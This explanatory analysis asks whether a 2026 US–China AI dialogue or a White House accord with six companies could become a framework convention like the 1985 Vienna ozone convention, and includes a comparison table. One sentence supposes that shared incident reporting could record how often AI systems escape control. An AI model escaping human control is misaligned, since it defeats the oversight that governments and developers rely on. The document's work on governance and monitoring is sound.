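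Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries would exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would limit one use of AI, but he did not say how it would be checked.

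### Whether either agreement is a framework convention

The Vienna Convention also began without limits, so the accord or the dialogue could still be a first step. But Vienna created legal duties between governments and a procedure for adding limits later.

| Feature | Vienna, 1985 | White House accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the commitment | 20 states and the European Community at first | Six companies, with the US president | Two states |
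| Legal force | Binding once in force | Voluntary | Political agreement, with no treaty |
| Information exchanged | Research, monitoring, production and use | Audit reports to company boards | Incident warnings and testing methods |
| Route to binding limits | Later protocols, with 1987 as a target | Possible future laws, no date | None announced |

The accord is closer to an industry code of conduct than to a framework convention. It could prepare American companies for regulation, but it gives other governments no say in the rules and no right to see the audits.

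The dialogue is more like the Vienna Convention because governments are sharing information about a danger that crosses borders. If both governments required companies to report incidents using the same definition, they could record how often AI systems escape control, data that researchers now lack. They could then ask the same experts to test models in both countries. To turn the dialogue into a framework convention, they would also have to open it to other states and agree on how to negotiate limits.

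The two governments have not jointly proposed that. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The Toronto Group and the European Community disagreed just as openly in 1985 about how to limit CFCs, but each proposed a limit it was prepared to accept.
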